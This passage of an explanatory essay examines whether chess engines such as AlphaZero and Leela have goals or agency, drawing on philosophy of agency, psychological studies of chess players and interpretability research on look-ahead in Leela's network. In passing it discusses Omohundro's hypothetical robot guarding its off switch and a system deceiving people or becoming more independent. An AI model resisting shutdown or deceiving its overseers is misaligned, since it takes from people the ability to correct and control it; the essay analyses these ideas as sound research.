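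Computer scientists make a similar distinction between *model-based* and *model-free* learning. A model-based learner predicts what an action will lead to and calculates the action's value from that prediction. A model-free learner, such as a Q-learning program, stores a value for the action itself. Suppose pressing produces a pellet half the time, a pellet is worth 10, and the effort of pressing costs 1. Both learners value a press at 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If illness lowers a pellet's value to −10, the model-based learner recalculates and gets −6, so it stops. The model-free learner still stores 4, so it keeps pressing. If it corrects a tenth of each error, its first press without a pellet lowers the stored value only to 3.5.

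AlphaZero meets Dickinson's first condition, because it uses the rules of chess to predict the position that each move leads to. Its developers supplied this knowledge, which would matter to Dretske, but Dickinson requires only that behaviour depend on it. AlphaZero meets the second condition in part. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules supply the score, so a change in what a win is worth would affect the next search. Otherwise the search relies on the network's stored estimates, which would stay the same until someone retrained the network. AlphaZero is therefore goal-directed in Dickinson's sense near checkmate, but in the opening its search relies on values that work more like habits.

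*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the counterfactual outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of an agent. AlphaZero meets this condition more easily, since its search tree consists almost entirely of such outcomes and the proposal doesn't require their values to be up to date.

### Degrees of artificial agency

Dung thinks no single condition captures everything people want from the concept of agency, and proposes five dimensions instead. The table applies them to AlphaZero.

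| Dimension | What it measures | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Whether attributing goals helps to predict the system; at a higher level, whether it derives the value of actions from their outcomes | Has the basic level fully and the higher level in part |
| Autonomy | Whether it starts its own activity, and how far it relies on learning rather than built-in knowledge | Learned almost everything, but computes a move only when another program or person requests one |
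| Efficacy | How far it affects the world without anyone's help | Very low, since it affects only a game |
| Planning | How far ahead it can plan, with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value | Substantial, but limited to one game |
| Intentionality | Whether it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | Some features of belief, no reflection |

Dung lists a chess engine as a minimal example of goal-directedness. Dung considers the use of Monte Carlo simulation by AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, enough to show that it plans. A system with no goal-directedness scores zero on every dimension of agency, because starting or changing things would then have no systematic purpose.

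On this account, one system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so many pairs of systems cannot be ranked. For example, AlphaZero plans, which a bacterium does not, but the bacterium moves without anyone prompting it and affects the physical world, so neither is more of an agent overall.

Dung suggests that goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning all bear on whether a system might seek power. This helps explain how AlphaZero can be a good example of planning but a poor model of a power-seeking machine. Dung adds that low autonomy and efficacy do not guarantee safety, since a system might deceive people into acting for it or find ways to become more independent. None of these dimensions measures whether a system represents its own operation, which matters to the argument about Omohundro's robot. Two robots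 could have the same profile even if only one of them represented its off switch.

### Norms that a system sets for itself

A widely used textbook definition says that an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it. By that standard AlphaZero is an agent, but so is almost anything with an input and an output. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), propose three stricter conditions:

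1. *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the line.
2. *Interactional asymmetry*: the system, more than its environment, modulates the interaction between them.
3. *Normativity*: it does so according to norms that come from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standards.

They apply these conditions to the first five cases below. The last row extends the comparison to AlphaZero.

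| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | Only weakly | No | No |

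Individuality requires a network of processes in which each depends on another, helps to keep another going, and would run down if isolated. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together. AlphaZero has no such network. The numbers in its memory don't decay when the program is idle, and its search does nothing to maintain the computer it runs on. Its developers decided what counts as part of AlphaZero.

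Asymmetry is harder to define. Using more energy than the environment can't be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical influence doesn't work well either, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in much the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues write the interaction as

**dS/dt = F<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)**
**dE/dt = G<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)**
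**Δp = H<sub>T</sub>(S), with p ∈ Q**

where S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The third adds that, during some interval T, the system changes one or more of those conditions, p. The diver does this by jumping, which replaces standing on rock with falling through air. AlphaZero's moves change what its opponent can legally do next, but the opponent's moves change AlphaZero's options in the same way.

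AlphaZero clearly fails the third condition, because its designers chose the scale of +1, 0 and −1. Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems that only optimise an externally fixed function are not models of agency. People also get many of their norms from the society around them, but Barandiaran and colleagues answer that a person takes on these norms and is then affected by success or failure. A defeat in self-play does affect AlphaZero, since training adjusts the network, but even losing every game wouldn't threaten anything that keeps the program running.

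Barandiaran and colleagues do not limit agency to living things. They suggest that habits or patterns of brain activity could also sustain themselves in the required way, and a machine might too. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still bases agency on self-maintaining organisation, from the simplest protocells to human autonomy.

Omohundro's robot shows why this account is a poor guide to danger. The robot guards its off switch, so it acts to maintain itself. However, it does this to win games, a norm its designers fixed, whereas the bacterium's norms arise from what it needs to stay alive. A machine could therefore resist shutdown effectively and still not be an agent in this sense.

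### Choosing a frame of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system is an agent or a non-agent only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices that the observer must make first. The paper divides Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency into four properties and argues that each depends on one of these choices.

The first choice is where to draw the system's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. With AlphaZero, the system could be the network alone, the network and its search, or the network, search and training procedure together.

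Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes. In a causal model that contains only positions and moves, AlphaZero is the source of its moves. If the model also includes the designers' decisions, the observer might trace the moves back to those decisions.

An observer must also choose how to rule out trivial goals, since every behaviour fits some goal. For example, one could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° has the goal of doing so.

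The last property is adaptivity, or whether inputs influence what the system does. Once trained, AlphaZero adapts in the sense that it plays different moves in different positions, but not in the sense of changing how it chooses them.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. They call the choices arbitrary, but finding two frames that give opposite verdicts does not show that both are equally good. Barandiaran and colleagues would also dispute the claim about boundaries. They require a system to define its own boundary because, if an observer had to draw it, a second observer would have to draw the first observer's boundary, and so on without end. In a cell, the processes that sustain one another mostly determine the boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues are less confident about asymmetry, and admit that a modeller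 often has to choose what counts as changing the conditions of an interaction and what counts as part of it.

The argument is more convincing for chess engines, because nothing in AlphaZero's organisation favours one boundary over another. As with measures of goal-directedness, the purpose of the inquiry can still favour one. Someone who wants to know whether an engine would interfere if its user tried to close it should consider the program running at the time, which is usually a copy that has finished training, together with its search.

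## What studies of chess players show about search, recognition and goals

On almost any account of agency, a person trying to win a chess game is pursuing a goal. Human players are therefore a good test of how far having a goal depends on searching. If players with the same goal search very different amounts, or hardly at all, then the goal and the search must be at least partly separate. Psychologists have been measuring how chess players search since the 1940s.

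### De Groot's grandmasters and Chase and Simon's chunks

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. His main comparison, published in 1946, was between five world-class grandmasters and five experts, strong players well below that level. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) gives the figures for the position de Groot used most. On average, the grandmasters considered 35 positions and the experts 31, and their longest lines were 6.8 and 6.6 plies. But the grandmasters chose better moves, averaging 4.8 on a scale from 0 (losing) to 5 (winning), while the experts averaged 2.6. The grandmasters also decided about three minutes sooner.

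De Groot found that grandmasters and weaker players searched about equally far, but the grandmasters looked at better moves. He found a much larger difference between them in a memory task. After seeing a position for 2 to 15 seconds, the stronger players recalled far more of it.

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory task and added positions with randomly placed pieces. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) reports that a master's advantage over weaker players almost disappeared on the random boards. Masters therefore do not simply have better memories. Chase and Simon proposed that masters recognise *chunks*, small groups of pieces that they have seen many times and stored as units. They identified chunks partly by timing, since players tended to put down the pieces of one chunk within two seconds of each other.

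According to this *chunking theory*, a chunk also brings to mind moves, plans and judgements that go with it. For example, a king hemmed in behind its own pawns may suggest a checkmate along the back row. So a master can find good moves without generating many bad ones. Early estimates were that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, and later computer simulations suggested that a grandmaster needs at least 300,000.

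The theory has needed some revision. Later experiments found a small advantage for strong players on random boards, which makes sense if players who know more patterns find a few of them by chance. A more serious problem was that players could remember several boards shown one after another, although storing a new chunk in long-term memory should be slow under the theory. Gobet and Simon's *template theory* therefore added larger patterns, called templates, which have a fixed core and slots that a player can quickly fill with the details of a position.

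Eye-tracking supports the idea that recognition comes before search. Charness and colleagues recorded players' eye movements as they chose a move. In the first five fixations, which take little more than a second, experts looked at the important squares more often than weaker players did.

### Holding's objection and the effect of harder positions

The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that de Groot had missed real differences in search. Each group had only five players, and the groups were too close in strength. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) point out that even the weaker group was about 600 points above the average player's rating of 1500. A 200-point lead gives a player about a 76% chance of winning.

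Gobet tested the objection with a wider range of players. In 1986, 48 Swiss men, twelve at each of four skill levels, thought aloud about de Groot's position for up to half an hour.

| Level (rating) | Quality of move (0–5) | First moves considered | Positions considered | Average depth in plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (2200–2450) | 4.6 | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 |
| Experts (2000–2200) | 3.3 | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 |
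| Class A (1800–2000) | 2.3 | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 |
| Class B (1600–1800) | 2.5 | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 |

Average search depth rose by about 0.6 ply for every 200 rating points, so Holding was right that stronger players look further ahead. But the effect is small, and the differences in the number of positions searched were not statistically reliable. A class A player searched the longest line, at 23 plies. Gobet suggests that the player could not judge the positions he was reaching and so did not know when to stop.

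Players' ratings explained 29% of the variation in the quality of the moves they chose, and still explained 18% after Gobet controlled for the measures of search. Something other than the amount of search was therefore helping the better players. Recognition is the obvious candidate, although the experiment did not measure it directly.

Template theory gives a reason why search might change so little with skill. Stored patterns help players generate moves, so they can search deeper, but the patterns also help them judge the resulting positions, so they can stop sooner. The second effect may be stronger among the very best players. In tactical positions that Pertti Saariluoma studied, players rated around 2200 considered an average of 52 positions, while an international master and a grandmaster considered 23.

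De Groot's position was also fairly easy for strong players. When Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players very complex positions, search depth, speed and the number of positions considered all rose strongly with skill. Strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. When the same players had at most ten seconds to choose a move, they behaved as theories of recognition predict. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that experts switch between search and recognition depending on the demands of the task.

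This is the most convincing reading of the dispute because it explains why studies that used different positions disagreed. It also fits a later repeat of de Groot's study, *Expertise in complex decision making*, in which Connors, Burns and Campitelli gave two positions to 22 players, including six grandmasters. The stronger players searched faster, but the results otherwise supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

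### Practice and planning depth in a simpler game

Think-aloud studies depend on what players can put into words, and chess is so complicated that researchers have struggled to build models that predict an individual's moves. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems by using a simpler game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board.

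One model of a human player works much like a small chess engine. It scores a position with a weighted sum of certain patterns of pieces, and its tree search always extends the line that looks best for both sides and drops poor branches. To imitate human mistakes, it adds random error to the scores and sometimes leaves out a pattern. Researchers fitted the model to each person's moves and used the length of the best line in its tree to measure that person's planning depth. In games that 40 people played against each other, the model correctly predicted 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to. Versions without tree search predicted people's choices less well.

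Thirty people then practised over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. The weights they gave to the patterns did not get more accurate. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 points of a 90-point gain in rating to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Data from 1,000 mobile app users gave similar results, except that these users started with less accurate weights and improved them too.

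The laboratory participants had the same aim throughout and scored positions in roughly the same way. They got better at winning because they searched further and missed less.

The estimated depths warrant some caution. The model estimates that people plan four to six steps ahead, which is more than they report, partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. Adding a rule for stopping early lowers the estimates, but the effect of practice remains. With 20 seconds per move instead of 5, people planned further ahead but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

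Experienced players were better at reconstructing the patterns the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that better recognition of these patterns lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan further ahead.

### How people play a game for the first time

People search far less when a game is new to them. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 121 variations on noughts and crosses and similar games. The games differed in board size, the number of pieces needed in a row and other rules. In some, the first player to complete a line lost.

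The study compared people with a model called the Intuitive Gamer. The model searches only one move ahead and scores moves higher if they advance its own line or block the opponent's. To evaluate a whole game, it simulates about six games against itself. The main alternative was a version that searches about five moves deep with a more refined scoring rule, modelled on the kind of player described by van Opheusden and colleagues.

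In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated how likely each side was to win. The Intuitive Gamer model explained 81% of the variation in their estimates from game to game, about as much as the noise in the data allows. The deeper model explained 65%, and a model that plays at random explained 47%. Another 302 people played some of the games once each, against other beginners. The Intuitive Gamer explained their moves best in 37 of 41 games. It did less well in games where completing a line loses, and deeper models caught up towards the end of a game.

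These beginners did not search deeply, but their moves were not random. When Collins and colleagues removed the model's preference for winning lines, it matched people's judgements less well.

### Whether recognition makes search unnecessary for a goal

Experts play well even when they have almost no time to search. Gobet cites studies in which strict time limits did little harm to experts' play, both in speed chess and in simultaneous displays, where one grandmaster plays many opponents at once. In *Expertise and the representation of space*, Connors and Campitelli (2014) discuss Leone and colleagues' analysis of more than 175,000 online games. Experts were less inclined than novices to move a piece near the one that had just moved, and this was equally true whether players had three minutes or fifteen for the whole game.

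The evidence partly supports the claim that pursuing a goal doesn't require search, since a move can serve a player's goal even if no search produced it. A grandmaster who recaptures a piece instantly wants to win just as much as when she thinks for twenty minutes, and the class A player who looked 23 plies ahead presumably didn't want to win more than the masters did.

Many of the patterns that chess players recognise come from earlier searches. Chassy and Gobet analysed 76,562 games from 2008 to measure how long players of different strengths followed known sequences of opening moves. They estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 such moves, and describe this knowledge as "compiled search" because players and analysts worked it out over decades and a student can now learn it ready-made. Leela's policy similarly records the results of Leela's earlier searches.

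None of these studies found a strong player who could only recognise patterns. Campitelli and Gobet's players relied on recognition when they had ten seconds and searched extensively when the position was hard and they had time. This flexibility is much better evidence of an aim than the quick moves are. A quick, familiar move might be just a habit, like the lever-pressing of an overtrained rat. Saariluoma gave masters positions in which they could force checkmate in two ways, and they usually chose the familiar way even though it took longer. Habit would produce this choice, but someone who wants to win might also sensibly make it, since both ways win.

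The beginners in Collins and colleagues' experiments are in some ways a better test than grandmasters. They had no stock of patterns for the particular game they were playing, so habit explains less of what they did, although most would have known noughts and crosses. They still played to win, looking about one move ahead. Since even that counts as search, the experiments suggest that a person can pursue a goal in a new situation with very little search, but not that she can do it with none.

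So if a machine chooses a move without searching, that is not evidence that it lacks a goal, and strong play by recognition is not evidence that it has one. This also applies to chess networks that play well without a search program.

### When players stop to think

A player also has to decide how long to think. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined this decision in 12.5 million games played on Lichess. For each position, they used Stockfish 14 to estimate how much a player would gain by thinking:

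**ΔU = U(m<sub>deep</sub>) − U(m<sub>quick</sub>)**

where

- m<sub>quick</sub> is the move Stockfish prefers after looking one ply ahead;
- m<sub>deep</sub> is the best move it finds with a search of about 15 plies;
- U is the chance of winning after a move, according to the deep search.

The queen capture in the minimax example looks best at one ply but loses the queen. If it leaves a 10% chance of winning and the best move leaves 55%, thinking long enough to find the best move raises the chance of winning by 45 percentage points. Thinking longer gains nothing when the deep search chooses the same move as the quick look.

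Players spent longer on positions where thinking had more benefit. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was modestly stronger among higher-rated players.

A player can't know before thinking whether thinking will change her mind. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an *expected* benefit, which treats the value of each move as uncertain and is high when several moves might turn out to be best. Expected benefit predicted thinking time better than ΔU did. Even in positions where a deep search would not have changed the move, players thought for longer when the expected benefit was high. The calculation still uses information players don't have, because it takes the amount of uncertainty from the result of the deep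 search.

Thinking also uses up time, and a player whose clock runs out loses. Russek and colleagues measured how much using time reduces the chance of winning by comparing how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. Each extra second reduced it more than the one before, and the reduction was greatest when little time remained. A player who weighed this correctly against the benefit of thinking would think longer as the benefit rose, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and the players did so. This pattern could have other causes, since people generally take longer over harder choices, and the extra time tends to level off as the difficulty increases. The chess players also moved fastest at the beginning and end of a game, whereas an ideal player would speed up steadily as the clock ran down.

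These results are evidence that the goal of winning guides how chess players search as well as which moves they play. A player who saves her time for difficult positions is regulating her thinking by how much it helps her win. Scoring positions well does not produce this by itself. An engine with an excellent evaluation function can still waste time on obvious moves if it searches every position to the same depth.

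This doesn't require her to calculate benefits or costs, and Russek and colleagues don't claim that she does. A rule of thumb such as "slow down when several moves look good" might be enough. Nor does it set people apart from engines, since programmers have long given chess programs rules for dividing up their time, based on the stage of the game, the complexity of the position or what the search has found so far. Such an engine manages one of its own resources in order to win, which is a small part of what Omohundro's robot does. But the resource is a few minutes on a clock, and the engine cannot get more except by playing chess.

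### Chess players away from the board

People who plan well in chess may also plan well elsewhere. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) compared 25 Argentine players, including seven grandmasters, with 25 psychology students of similar age who did not play.

| Task | Chess players | Non-players |
|---|---|---|
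| Tower of London: work out how to move balls between pegs to match a target | 98% correct | 72% correct |
| Cognitive reflection: sums with a tempting wrong answer | 69% correct | 25% correct |
| Money now or more money later | 49% chose later | 24% chose later |

One of the sums is to work out the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents is tempting. Chess players need similar restraint when the first move they think of is not the best. In a fourth task, which involved gambles, the evidence for any difference was very weak.

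Campitelli and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish whether chess improves planning or attracts people who already plan well. Two earlier studies compared chess players with non-players on the Tower of London. One found that chess players did better, and the other, which limited thinking time, found no difference.

Whatever the cause, the chess players could plan towards a new target, and so could the students most of the time. Stockfish cannot attempt a Tower of London puzzle at all. A person can plan in tasks other than chess, and her reasons for playing chess also extend beyond the game.

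### Winning as one aim among others

None of these experiments measured what a player's wish to win involves beyond the search used to pursue it, so what follows is an argument, though some of the evidence is relevant to it.

A hypothetical chess player enters a weekend tournament. She studies her first opponent's favourite openings on Friday evening, before there is any position to search. She loses on Saturday and comes back on Sunday still hoping to finish high. In the last round she has the better position but accepts a draw, because half a point is enough for first prize. If the hospital had rung to say her daughter was ill, she would have resigned and left. The following evening she plays her daughter and quietly leaves her queen where the girl can take it.

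A chess player's wish to win explains why she enters games, and it lasts from one game to the next, but she gives it up when something else matters more. She can't make these choices by searching through chess positions, because they require comparing the game or its result with something outside the game. Stockfish makes no such choices. Someone starts it on a position, and no goal of winning remains in the program after the game.

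Collins and colleagues provide some evidence about the first and last of these abilities. They asked 246 people how much fun each new game would be before anyone had played it. People preferred games that were evenly balanced, rewarded thinking and were neither very short nor very long. When people did play, either player could offer a draw, and opponents accepted 83 of 142 offers. An exploratory analysis suggests that players in this short online experiment cared about more than winning. They seem to have weighed their chances of winning against the downside of playing on, and to have been somewhat more willing to continue a game that was likely to be fun.

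As computation, these choices seem to be only more searching and scoring, over a wider range of options. Collins and colleagues, for example, model the decision about a draw as a comparison of values. A programmer could write software that picks tournaments, runs Stockfish in each one and withdraws when the entry fee is too high. Such a system might have a goal that lasts beyond a single game, but the goal would belong to the whole system, not to the engine inside it.

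The abilities to enter games and to keep to the aim across them allow a goal to outlast a single search. The third ability, giving the goal up for other ends, is not necessary for having a goal, since a person too obsessed with chess to give it up still has one. Omohundro's robot has the first two abilities but lacks the third.

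## Look-ahead inside a chess network that runs no search

Chess networks, like strong human players, can play well without calculating variations. With its search program switched off, a network computes a move from the position in one fixed series of steps. It may do this purely by recognising patterns, or some of those steps may amount to looking ahead.

### Strong play without a search program

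Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search-based chess engine's skill a network could learn. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, at 50 milliseconds per move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. They then trained a *transformer* to predict these estimates. A transformer is a layered network in which each part of the input can draw information from the other parts.

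The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never generates the opponent's replies. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization can't explain this result, because under 2% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

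The same network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost positions that programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, or that the two groups' ratings are not comparable. They also ran a tournament of their own, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Player | How it looks ahead | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
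|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | Scores each legal move once | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy only | No search program | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output only | Scores the position after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Tree search | 2935 | 100.0% |

Search still adds much to Leela's strength, as 400 simulations raise its rating by 566 points over its policy alone. The table also shows that "without search" can mean different things. Choosing a move with Leela's value output requires scoring the position after each legal move, which is a search one ply deep. Leela's policy is a clearer example of play without search, because one run of the network gives a probability to every legal move.

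Ruoss and colleagues' program had trouble finishing games it was winning. In one game it could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and the network gave both options the maximum score. The program keeps no record of which mating sequence it has started, so it might switch to another on the next turn and eventually fail to win. The network's estimate determined every move, but it was too coarse to show whether the program was making progress. The researchers fixed this by using Stockfish whenever the network rated all of the top five moves above 99% to win.

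*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. But the training only required the network to match Stockfish's results, so its playing strength doesn't show that it computes them the way Stockfish does. Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out whether it looks ahead.

### Positions that call for looking ahead

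Jenner and colleagues did this with Leela's policy. They expected the network to look ahead only in some positions, so they began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line, and kept those most likely to require it. They count moves in plies, so the third move in a line is the player's own next turn. They discarded a puzzle if

- a much smaller network gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%, since the puzzle might then be easy to solve by rules of thumb;
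- Leela gave any of the player's moves less than 50%, since there would then be little reason to expect it to represent the winning line;
- the smaller network gave the opponent's reply less than 50%, since the line might then not be forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only answer is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move.

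Leela's network is convenient to study this way because each of its 15 layers keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. At the end, the network scores a move using only the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares involved in them. In the example, information about the coming checkmate would be stored on h4.

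### Three lines of evidence

Jenner and colleagues began with activation patching. For the example puzzle, they made a small change on h6 so that the knight move was no longer good but the smaller network's answer stayed almost the same. This helped exclude changes that simple rules of thumb would detect. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If the probability of the knight move fell sharply, that square held information the network needed.

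In the early layers, the most important square was h6, as expected, since it was the only one that differed. In the late layers it was g6, where the knight lands. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook will give checkmate on White's next turn.

The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect as the fall in the log-odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, except the first move's target and the changed square. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

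The second line of evidence concerns how information moves between squares. A transformer moves it through *attention heads*, each of which gives every pair of squares a weight that sets how much information one takes from the other. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the example, this would be from h4 to g6, so that the coming checkmate can influence the choice of the knight move. Setting the single weight for this transfer to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. It typically had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together.

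Other heads appear to compute the consequences of future moves. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles with longer lines, they blocked information leaving the third move's target square only in the heads that matched the piece arriving there. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

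The third line of evidence is a probe trained to read the third move's target square from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe can detect information that a network never uses, but the patching results show that this network does use the information stored at that square.

Together, these results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead, in the sense that it uses information about specific future moves to choose its present one. This doesn't require the network to simulate the game step by step. Leela may have learned to recognise a pattern that links a knight sacrifice with a rook on the h-file, much as a master might.

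The evidence also comes from a narrow set of positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were much weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues traced only one line of play in each position, so they did not test whether the network compares different lines, as a search would.

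### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the study to the fifth and seventh moves of a line. The seventh move is the player's own move three turns later. Probes on Leela predicted its target square only weakly, though better than probes on a random network, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

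Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, such as the knight sacrifice, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one. L12H12 was most important in these puzzles, while patching single heads had little effect when all three moves landed on different squares. The same pattern also mattered later in a line. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in 11223, where the third and fourth moves land on the same square, but almost none in 11233, where the fourth and fifth do. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances into the future.

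The most search-like result comes from 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves, A and B. Patching the square of the third move in B's line often made the network more likely to choose A, and patching the corresponding square in A's line often made it more likely to choose B. What would happen after each move thus affected the choice between them. A comparison of the two lines should produce this result, but so could two separate patterns competing for the same output.

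Cruz accepts that these experiments can't show whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. They also don't show whether Leela's policy is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Cruz found signs that the network compares options, but no one has identified an internal objective that it uses to score them.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of positions in which Leela's policy doesn't play the winning move even though the network's look-ahead finds that move.

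The *logit lens* shows which move a network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. It removes the contributions of all later layers and passes the remaining activity to the output stage. The resulting policies can play chess, though weakly. In a tournament, the policy from layer 9 had a rating of 1055 and the policy from layer 13 had 1670, compared with 2268 for the full network.

In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer but not in the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the correct first move, so the network can finish these lines even though it doesn't choose the move that begins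 them.

In one forgotten puzzle, the player can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows the probability of this move and of two quiet alternatives at three stages. The last column shows the chance of winning in the position after each move, according to the network's value output.

| Move | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output | Chance of winning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
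| Queen takes on f1 | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.2% |

Early layers tend to favour captures of any kind, so the correct move can rank first in a middle layer simply because it is a capture. In this puzzle, the queen capture already had a 46% probability after the first layer. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and probes could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the queen puzzle, zeroing the key weight in L12H12 cut the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

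They also tested whether the middle-layer solution depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still top-ranked one layer before the end. Cutting the same weight in L12H12 removed the correct move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the head's strongest other connection. Also cutting a similar connection in a second head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. Information could still reach the first move's square by other routes, so these figures are minimum estimates of how often the solution depended on look-ahead, but some of the remaining solutions may owe more to a general bias toward captures and checks.

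### A learned preference for safe play

The moves that disappear have a lot in common. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they took features such as king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function and calculated how much each layer's policy would change them on average:

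**Δc = Σ π(m) × (c(s′) − c(s))**

π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and c(s) and c(s′) are the values of the feature before and after the move. Suppose the layer gives probability 0.7 to a move that improves the king's safety by 20 points and 0.3 to one that reduces it by 30. Its Δc for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5. Across 10,000 ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

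The researchers then used *steering*, shifting the network's activity in layer 13 to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same shift, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that the researchers had not used to choose the shift.

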